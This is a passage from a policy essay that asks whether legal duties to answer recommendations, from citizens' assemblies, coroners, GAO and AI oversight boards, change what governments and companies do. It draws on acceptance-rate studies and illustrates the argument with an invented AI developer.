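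The grade was easy to report but crude. The members were judging how the government had treated their own work, which encourages harsh marking, and a minister cannot tell from a single average which answer was poor. The question also concerned the effect on emissions, so a well-reasoned refusal would have scored badly for not reducing them, whereas the Meta Oversight Board's tracker can give a refusal a good grade for the quality of the response.

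A table from the Convention citoyenne pour le climat (2021) was more useful because it compared the proposals with the bill one by one. For instance, the bill made wider use of environmental impact labels on products depend on an assessment of trials. The Convention noted that the bill did not make clear which trials or what the assessment would involve, an omission a minister could fix with an amendment.

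Terra Nova's *Citizen's Climate Convention* concludes that a few principles should be written into law and enforceable against whoever commissions an assembly, including the commissioner's commitment. If French law had required ministers to accept, change or reject each proposal by a set date and give their reasons, Macron's promise to submit the proposals "without filter" would have mattered much less.

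### Ireland's route to a referendum

Irish governments have made more modest promises and kept some important ones. Ireland can change its constitution only by referendum. The Convention on the Constitution began in 2012 with 66 citizens, 33 politicians and a chair. The government promised to answer each of its recommendations in parliament within four months and, if it accepted one, to say when it expected to hold any referendum. The Convention recommended same-sex marriage in 2013, and 62% of voters approved it in May 2015. On the same day, 73% rejected another idea from the Convention, a lower minimum age for presidents.

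A second body, the Citizens' Assembly, considered abortion, which the constitution then banned in nearly all cases. It consisted of 99 citizens and a judge, who chaired it. In April 2017 the citizens voted to replace the ban with a provision allowing parliament to legislate on abortion, and 64% wanted abortion to be lawful without the woman having to give a reason, at least early in pregnancy.

Parliament then set up a committee of its own members, which took further evidence and reported that December. The committee agreed with much of the Assembly's advice but rejected some of it, including the view of most Assembly members that abortion should be allowed where the foetus had a serious abnormality that was unlikely to be fatal. In May 2018, 66% of voters approved the change to the constitution.

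The committee did the work that East Belgium gives to its Citizens' Council. Its members were still in office after the Assembly had finished, and they had to take a public position on the Assembly's proposals. The referendum also gave the government something definite to do, so the government could hardly claim to be doing it already, whereas Meta can claim that it already does what its Board recommends.

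But a government can alter a recommendation before it reaches the voters. A later assembly wanted to replace the constitution's passage on women's duties in the home with one obliging the state to take reasonable measures to support care. The government's text said only that the state would "strive" to support care within families. In March 2024, 74% of voters rejected the government's text. They had many reasons, and might also have rejected the assembly's wording, which was not on the ballot.

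### Citizens' panels on AI

Most panels on AI have had weaker promises than these. In early 2024, while Belgium held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU, its government brought together 60 residents, drawn by lot, to discuss artificial intelligence over three weekends. The organisers wanted the panel's messages to inform the EU's plans for the next five years. Belgium could promise to pass the messages on, but it could not promise that the other 26 governments would answer them. EU leaders adopted the plans in June 2024, a few days before Belgium's presidency ended. The short text mentions AI among other technologies but contains no response to the panel.

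East Belgium's fourth assembly was on digital technology, a broader subject than AI. It had a stronger claim to a response because the 2019 decree covered it, and its members knew who had to answer them. The government presented its digital strategy to the assembly in March 2024. According to Mehr Demokratie, the strategy took up several recommendations, including accessible services for older people and a choice between dealing with the administration digitally or on paper.

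AI companies have consulted larger groups. In October 2023 Meta and Stanford University brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss how AI chatbots should behave. The organisers prepared proposals for the participants to discuss and polled them before and after. In 2025 Stanford announced a similar forum on AI agents with several companies, including Meta and Cohere. Such a poll can show what people think after hearing the arguments, but it doesn't give a company a recommendation that it must accept or reject. The company can just note that, say, 60% of participants favoured something.

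In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, invited about 1,000 Americans to help draft principles for a chatbot. Participants voted on one another's suggestions online. Anthropic turned the most widely supported ones into a set of principles, trained an experimental model on them and published the method. In March 2024 it announced that it had added one principle from this exercise, on respect for disability rights, to those for its Claude 3 models. That is more influence than many panels have. A duty to respond would also have required Anthropic to tell the participants what it had decided about the other principles, and why.

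A developer that wanted to do better could borrow from East Belgium. The invented company, for example, could ask 50 people chosen by lot how much risk to hospitals would justify delaying a useful model. That is partly a question of values, on which its directors have no special authority. The company could promise to answer each recommendation within 60 days and to discuss the answers with the members in public. It would also have to pay in advance for a few members to meet again six months later, because nobody else might have the money to bring them back.

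### Whether a reasoned refusal feels fairer

Supporters of reasoned answers often assume that people will accept a refusal more readily if it is explained. Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere tested a related question in an online survey experiment with 3,102 people in Belgium. Participants read about a decision that followed either an ordinary process among elected politicians or advice from citizens drawn by lot, which the government adopted in some versions and not in others. Compared with the ordinary process, consulting citizens tended to raise political support if the government fully adopted their advice and lowered it if the government did not.

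A government that plans to ignore an assembly may therefore do better not to convene one. But the experiment mainly compared adopting recommendations with rejecting them. To isolate the effect of giving reasons, researchers would have to describe the same rejected recommendation to everyone, give some people the government's explanation and tell the others that it never replied. They could then compare how fair each group found the decision.

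When an assembly discusses the answer to its recommendations, its members get a chance to speak. An older laboratory experiment tested how such a chance affects people's sense of fairness. Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley gave 179 students a task and a target. Some students could comment before the experimenter set the target, some could comment only once it was final, and others had no say. Those who commented beforehand found the procedure fairest, but even those who commented too late to change anything thought it fairer than those who had no say did.

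This suggests that a company or government could win goodwill with a hearing that changes nothing. It also fits what happened in East Belgium, where the second follow-up went more smoothly despite many more refusals. Gebauer and colleagues ask whether people accept refusals more willingly after a real dialogue, but they cannot tell from two assemblies that differed in subject, membership and how badly the pandemic disrupted them. Anna Stuers, who runs the secretariat, told Mehr Demokratie that detailed explanations of refusals help citizens to understand politics. But the members who resigned over nurses' training had also received an explanation, and still thought it was wrong.

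## Whether duties to respond change what is done

A duty to respond can succeed or fail at four points: whether the addressee answers, whether it answers on time, whether it accepts the recommendation, and whether it then does what it promised. Suppose the invented developer answers its board on day 59, agrees to repeat the hospital test and never does. The company has met its deadline and improved its acceptance rate, but it has learned nothing new about what its model could do to a hospital.

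Researchers know most about whether answers arrive, and least about whether the duty itself changes what anyone does.

### Coroners and the missing answers

The largest body of evidence comes from England and Wales, where coroners investigate sudden and unexplained deaths. A coroner who finds a risk that could kill other people must report it to whoever could reduce it, such as a hospital, a prison or a company. The recipient has 56 days to reply, unless the coroner allows longer. It must say what it has done or will do, and when, or explain why it will do nothing.

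*Death, social reform and the scrutiny of social welfare provision* explains that coroners have to report their concerns but do not have to recommend a remedy. A hospital can therefore reply without accepting or rejecting anything, so the reports are good evidence of whether recipients reply but poor evidence of whether they accept recommendations.

The law sets no penalty for failing to reply. The coroner cannot compel a reply or comment on whether it is adequate, according to the law firm Bevan Brittan's briefing *Non responses to prevention of future deaths PFD reports*.

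Estimates of how many reports go unanswered differ widely. Patient Safety Learning republishes a count by the Preventable Deaths Tracker, a research project at King's College London. Hill Dickinson's *The limits of PFD Reports* cites research on the deaths of mothers, and *Deaths from cardiovascular disease involving anticoagulants* covers patients who had taken drugs that prevent blood clots. Clyde & Co's *Prevention of Future Death reports* (2026) gives the official count for reports issued in 2024.

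| Reports counted | Share with no answer | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|
| All reports in the Tracker's analysis | 28%, and another 14% with only some of the answers due | Published answers |
| Deaths of mothers | 62% | Published answers |
| Deaths involving anticoagulants, reports to NHS bodies | 49% | Published answers |
| All reports issued in 2024 | About 2% with at least one answer missing | The Chief Coroner's annual report |

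Most of the gap probably comes from how researchers count answers. They look on the judiciary's website and treat a report as unanswered if they find no answer there. But the Chief Coroner, the judge who leads the coroners, publishes answers only "in most cases", according to Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Reports to Prevent Future Deaths (PFD reports)*, so some organisations must have sent replies that the researchers couldn't see. The counts also include earlier years, when organisations may have replied less often.

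The official figure is based on 16 reports out of 713, but the judiciary's list of missing answers still showed 29 reports from 2024 after its June 2026 update, which would be about 4%. Bevan Brittan put the share of missing answers at 15% when the first list came out, although the 46 reports on that list would be about 6% of 713.

So the real rate of non-response in 2024 was probably well below 28%. But a bereaved family who cannot find the hospital's answer know no more than if the hospital had never written one. An AI company should therefore have to publish its answer, because if only the board receives it, nobody else can tell whether the company responded.

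Organisations under the same duty also behave differently. According to Preventable Deaths Tracker's *Deaths in the NHS* (2024), the South East Coast and Yorkshire ambulance services had published answers to 67% of the reports sent to them, and the London Ambulance Service to 35%. All three do similar work, and none faces a penalty for failing to answer. Either some managers take the duty more seriously, or some answers are more likely to reach the website where they are published.

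Late answers seem to be a smaller problem than missing ones. NHS bodies received 118 of the reports on anticoagulants and answered 38% on time and 13% late, so about three-quarters of the answers that researchers could find were on time. Some of the late answers may have come within an extension. Government bodies did worse, answering three of 17 reports on time and two late, but 17 reports are too few to conclude much about a government.

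### Naming those who do not reply

At the end of 2024 the Chief Coroner, Alexia Durran, began publishing lists of organisations that had not replied. Clyde & Co's *Coroners seek new approach to encourage compliance* (2025) reports that the first list wrongly included at least one organisation that had replied, and that the firm had heard of others.

Naming organisations that had not replied brought in some answers. Bolt Burdon Kemp, a law firm that represents injured people and bereaved families, counted 50 organisations on the first list and saw an initial influx of replies by March 2025. It counted 41 on the next list, published that June, and concluded that the numbers were rising again.

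Later lists look better. After the June 2026 update, Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Non-responses to Prevention of Future Death (PFD) reports* (2026) showed these reports still waiting for an answer:

| Answers due | Reports still listed |
|---|---|
| January to mid-December 2024 | 25 |
| Mid-December 2024 to mid-June 2025 | 12 |
| Mid-June to mid-December 2025 | 9 |
| Mid-December 2025 to mid-June 2026 | 3 |

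The first period is nearly twice as long as the others, which explains only part of the fall. The judiciary removes an entry once the answer arrives, so the oldest list has had the most time to shrink, yet it is still the longest. This suggests organisations have become more likely to reply since the naming began.

It is weak evidence, because coroners' offices may have become better at recording the replies they receive. Coroners also issued fewer reports in 2025, down 8% from the year before to 654, according to *Coroners statistics 2025 England and Wales*.

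Being listed has not made every organisation reply. The Ministry of Justice, which is responsible for the law on coroners, appears in seven of the 25 oldest entries. Quora, an American question-and-answer website, should have replied by June 2024 and was still listed two years later. A hospital has reason to worry that its regulator will read the list, but a foreign technology company probably has less to lose from being on it.

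Clyde & Co warn of a two-tier system, in which organisations that care about their reputation reply and others ignore the duty without consequence. The Chief Coroner does not want coroners to have more power over organisations, because coroners are "judges, not regulators". Her guidance suggests that coroners tell the bereaved family and the other recipients when an organisation does not reply. If an answer is inadequate, the coroner can send it to a body that oversees the organisation. An AI board could likewise send a company's inadequate answer to a regulator, if its agreement with the company allowed this.

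### Acceptance, and what happens afterwards

Meghan Benton and Meg Russell published one of the most careful studies of acceptance in 2013. They followed recommendations that seven House of Commons select committees made between 1997 and 2010, when ministers were already expected by custom to reply within two months. The government accepted about 40% of the recommendations and carried out a similar share. It was more willing to make small changes, but about a third of the calls for significant change also succeeded.

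The recommendations in these two 40% shares are not necessarily the same. A minister can accept a proposal and then lose interest, or refuse one and adopt it years later under another name. A study of only the government's replies would miss both cases.

GAO, the audit office of Congress, keeps tracking its recommendations after agencies respond. The head of an agency has 180 days after a recommendation to tell Congress in writing what the agency has done or plans to do. GAO then checks progress at least once a year, publishes the status of each recommendation on its website, and looks for documentary evidence before recording that a recommendation produced a benefit.

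Agencies had implemented 77% of past recommendations after five years, according to GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025*. The year before, GAO had reported 70% after four years. Both figures probably describe the same recommendations, made in fiscal year 2020, and agencies had one more year to act before the later report, so the increase is not necessarily an improvement. GAO had just changed the measure from four years to five because, it said, government problems had become more complex and took agencies longer to deal with.

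GAO's rate is nearly twice the British committees' 40%, but this may be because its recommendations are easier to carry out rather than because its duty to respond works better. An auditor may ask a department to record who is responsible for a computer system, while a committee of MPs may ask it to reverse a policy that ministers campaigned on.

### The Pentagon agrees

Agencies do not always carry out the recommendations they agree with. In March 2022, GAO made seven recommendations to the US Department of Defense about its AI strategies, its list of AI projects and how its branches worked together. The department agreed with all seven. The web page for GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which GAO keeps up to date, now lists six as implemented.

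Two of those six might not count as successes for GAO's advice under a stricter standard. GAO had asked the department to plan its inventory of AI projects, and officials promised a plan by the end of 2022. They produced it after the White House budget office asked for one, following a presidential order of October 2023. GAO had also asked for a plan to bring users onto a shared platform for developing AI. The department dropped the platform and built alternatives, which GAO accepted as meeting its intent. GAO's decisions to count both are reasonable, but they reflect what the department did, regardless of why.

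The seventh recommendation was to define who does what when the department's branches collaborate on AI. In September 2024, officials expected to publish a charter the next month, followed by a directive on these roles. The charter came out that November. In August 2026, they were still working on the directive and estimated they would finish by April 2027, five years after the department agreed to the recommendation.

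GAO returned to the subject on 14 October 2026, examining how the department carries out "Responsible AI", its approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that a council meant to settle common problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and that the division in charge had filled three of its ten posts. GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on staffing.

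The department agreed with both recommendations, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. But its officials had told GAO during the review that they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts while their office was being restructured. The department faces no consequences for agreeing until somebody checks whether it has hired the staff. Its written statement to Congress is due by about 12 April 2027, and a useful one would include how many of the seven posts it will fill and when.

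Besides relying on the duty to respond, GAO asked Congress in *Artificial Intelligence* to consider directing the department to carry out earlier recommendations. ExecutiveGov's description of one of these closely matches the recommendation left open since 2022. GAO turned to Congress, which could order the department to act, after years of agreement and public tracking had not produced the document.

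The department has also been slow with its own plans. Of the 64 pieces of work it set itself in 2022 to make its AI responsible, 29 remained unfinished in April 2026. This may be partly because the principles behind them came in a memo that officials understood to be important but not binding, as the review's director told KJZZ in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). So its failure to finish what GAO recommended does not necessarily mean that it resists outside advice.

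### Why acceptance rates mislead

Suppose the invented board makes ten recommendations in its first year. Eight are small, such as repairing a broken link on the safety page, and two are to delay a launch. The company accepts the eight and refuses the two, so its acceptance rate is 80%. The next year the board makes only small recommendations, and the rate rises to 100% even though the company is no more willing to delay a launch than before.

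A study of Spanish town halls by Joan Font and colleagues (2018) suggests how strong this effect could be. It traced whether authorities adopted, changed or rejected 571 proposals from public participation exercises. Proposals did better when they were cheap, fitted existing policy and had support inside the town hall. The design of the exercise also mattered, but less. An adviser can therefore get a high acceptance rate by recommending cheap measures that officials already support.

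The addressee may also accept recommendations to do what it was going to do anyway. Meta's figure of 80%, for instance, does not separate changes its Oversight Board caused from changes Meta had already planned.

Acceptance rates can also understate an adviser's influence. Benton and Russell found that committees sometimes affected policy without making a recommendation, because officials considered how they would defend a decision if the committee questioned them. Similarly, if a company drops a risky feature because it would have to explain it to its board, that decision won't appear in a table of accepted recommendations. This kind of influence is the hardest to count, but it may be the most valuable effect of a duty to respond.

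### Before and after the duty in Victoria

Researchers would have to compare the same advisory body with and without a duty to respond to find out what the duty changes. The closest example is the Australian state of Victoria, where many people complained that organisations ignored coroners' recommendations. Since November 2009, organisations, but not ministers, have had to respond in writing within three months of receiving a recommendation, and the coroners' court must publish the responses online.

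Sutherland, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *What happens to coroners’ recommendations for improving public health and safety?*, surveyed organisations that had received recommendations in the first 33 months. The written answers could be vague, so the researchers asked the most senior person who knew what the organisation had actually done. Representatives of 90 organisations described what had happened to 164 recommendations:

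- They had acted on 60 (37%) because of the coroner.
- They had taken the recommended action on 59 (36%), but for another reason, most often because their own investigation had already called for it.
- They had not taken the recommended action on 45 (27%).

A public table of answers could easily have combined the first two groups into a success rate of 73%. The coroners could claim credit for about half of that, or 37%. Even that figure is generous, because in nine of the 60 cases it includes, the organisation had decided to act but was still considering what to do.

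Comparing acceptance rates before and after the duty does not show whether it helped, made no difference or did harm. A 2008 study by Ray Watterson and colleagues found that Victorian organisations accepted 39% of recommendations at least in part before the duty. The figure afterwards was 37%. But Watterson and colleagues could not establish what had happened to another 34% of the recommendations. If organisations had acted on all of those, the earlier rate would have been 73%, which is also the later rate if it includes action taken for other reasons. Sutherland and colleagues say that a direct comparison is not possible.

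Their survey cannot show how many organisations obeyed the duty either, because they invited only those that had already answered the coroner. About 40% of those invited did not take part, and nobody checked the answers of those that did. The researchers suggest treating 37% as an upper limit.

The reasons people gave are more informative. For 31 of the 60 recommendations they acted on, respondents said it was important that the answer was compulsory and would appear online. They cited the organisation's reputation for 37, and preventing injury or death for 56. They could choose several reasons, so many of the 31 would have gone ahead without the duty. If the duty had been decisive for all 31, it would have changed the outcome of 19% of all the recommendations. That would be a worthwhile effect for a rule that imposes little burden, but the estimate relies on people's accounts of their own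 motives.

Only 43 of the 90 organisations expected the new system to reduce preventable deaths and injuries. In England and Wales, too, little is known about whether coroners' reports prevent deaths. Mitu, Elsayed and colleagues (2026) noted this in *Does Regulation 28 Prevent Future Deaths?*, which reviewed studies of reports on deaths connected with mental health.

An AI company could run a better test without much difficulty. If it receives 40 recommendations a year, it could choose 20 at random, publish a reasoned answer to each within 60 days, and treat the other 20 as it does now. After two years, an outsider who did not know which recommendations had been chosen could check what the company had done about each one. The company's staff would know which answers were public and might neglect the other recommendations, so the test would be imperfect, but it would still be better than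 anything published so far.

### Boilerplate

The best-documented side effect of a duty to explain is uninformative explanations. Sridhar Arcot, Valentina Bruno and Antoine Faure-Grimaud (2010) studied 245 British listed companies between 1998 and 2004, when companies had to comply with a corporate governance code or explain why they had not. Compliance rose over the period, but companies that did not comply often gave standard explanations with very little information for shareholders.

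Public bodies sometimes give evasive answers even about deaths. *Institutional Abuse, Neglect and Harm in UK Community Mental Health Services* summarises Baker and colleagues' 2023 study of 210 answers to coroners about deaths linked to mental health. Some were generic and did not address the coroner's concerns. Others cited an existing policy that would not have prevented the death, or blamed another organisation.

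Spelling out what an explanation must contain does not always produce a detailed one. In 2021 the Financial Reporting Council, which is responsible for the British code, advised companies to give the background to a departure from the code, a convincing reason for it, any risks and how they would reduce them, and a date by which they expected to comply. Its later reviews of company reports still found explanations without enough detail. Organisations also still send generic answers to coroners' reports, although the regulations require them to describe the action and its timing or explain why there will be none.

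A list of what a response must contain therefore needs a reader who can reject a bad response. American accident investigators have that power, though their high acceptance rates do not prove that it produces better responses. English coroners lack it, and Baker's findings fairly describe what can happen as a result.

### Too many recommendations

A long list of recommendations can draw attention away from the important ones. Hill Dickinson suggests that as coroners issue more reports, executives, regulators and journalists may pay less attention to each. This is a law firm's opinion, but the researchers in Victoria faced a similar problem. They left out one case with more than 50 recommendations to three organisations because asking about each one would have been too much work for the people answering the survey.

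A single answer usually costs little. Of the 90 organisations in the survey, 71 put the cost of preparing their response at less than $20,000, including 20 that said it had cost nothing. One estimated more than $100,000. An AI company could afford many answers at the usual cost. It has a stronger case for limiting how many it must give if the few engineers who understand a model have to write every answer about it.

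GAO manages its large number of recommendations by ranking them. It made 1,833 new recommendations in fiscal year 2025, and sent 31 letters about the ones it considered most important to the heads of departments and agencies, who can act on them. It is hard to tell how well this works, because GAO chooses recommendations that have gone unimplemented and often involve large sums. If agencies still carry them out slowly, that may be because the recommendations are difficult, and the letters could still be helping.

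### Advisers who ask for less

An advisory body that wants a good acceptance rate has a reason to leave out its most demanding advice. GAO, for example, measures its own performance partly by the share of its recommendations that are implemented, with a target of 80%, and an auditor who knows the target may prefer a recommendation that an agency can finish in time. Direct evidence that advisory bodies hold back advice for this reason is hard to find, because there is no record of recommendations that were never written.

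The simplest remedy is to stop using the acceptance rate as a score. A board can report its large and small recommendations separately, as Benton and Russell did, so that a company's agreement to repair a link does not offset its refusal to delay a launch. Nobody seems to have tested whether separate reporting makes advisers bolder.

Consulting the addressee before making a recommendation is a riskier remedy. It can prevent bad advice. In Victoria, organisations said that 18 of the 45 recommendations they did not follow were impractical, and only 53 of the 90 organisations had had a chance to give the coroner information beforehand. But a company that sees a draft can press the board to soften it. The board could reduce this risk by publishing its first draft and the company's comments once it has adopted the final version.

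### Partial acceptance as a polite refusal

A company or government that does not want to reject a recommendation can accept a small part of it, or replace it with something easier, and report progress. East Belgium's answer on nurses' training counted as support but left out what the citizens had mainly wanted.

Besides making the addressee state which part of a recommendation it refuses, a rule can let someone other than the addressee decide when the matter is closed. GAO's page on the Pentagon, for example, describes what the department did on each of the six recommendations GAO has closed and why GAO considers that enough. A reader who thinks that dropping the shared platform was an evasion can use these facts to argue the point.

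GAO kept the seventh recommendation open when the charter came out in November 2024 because the directive on roles was still missing. If the department had judged its own progress, it could have called the charter partial implementation and declared the recommendation complete. GAO's decision has kept the gap visible for two years but has not yet led to the directive.
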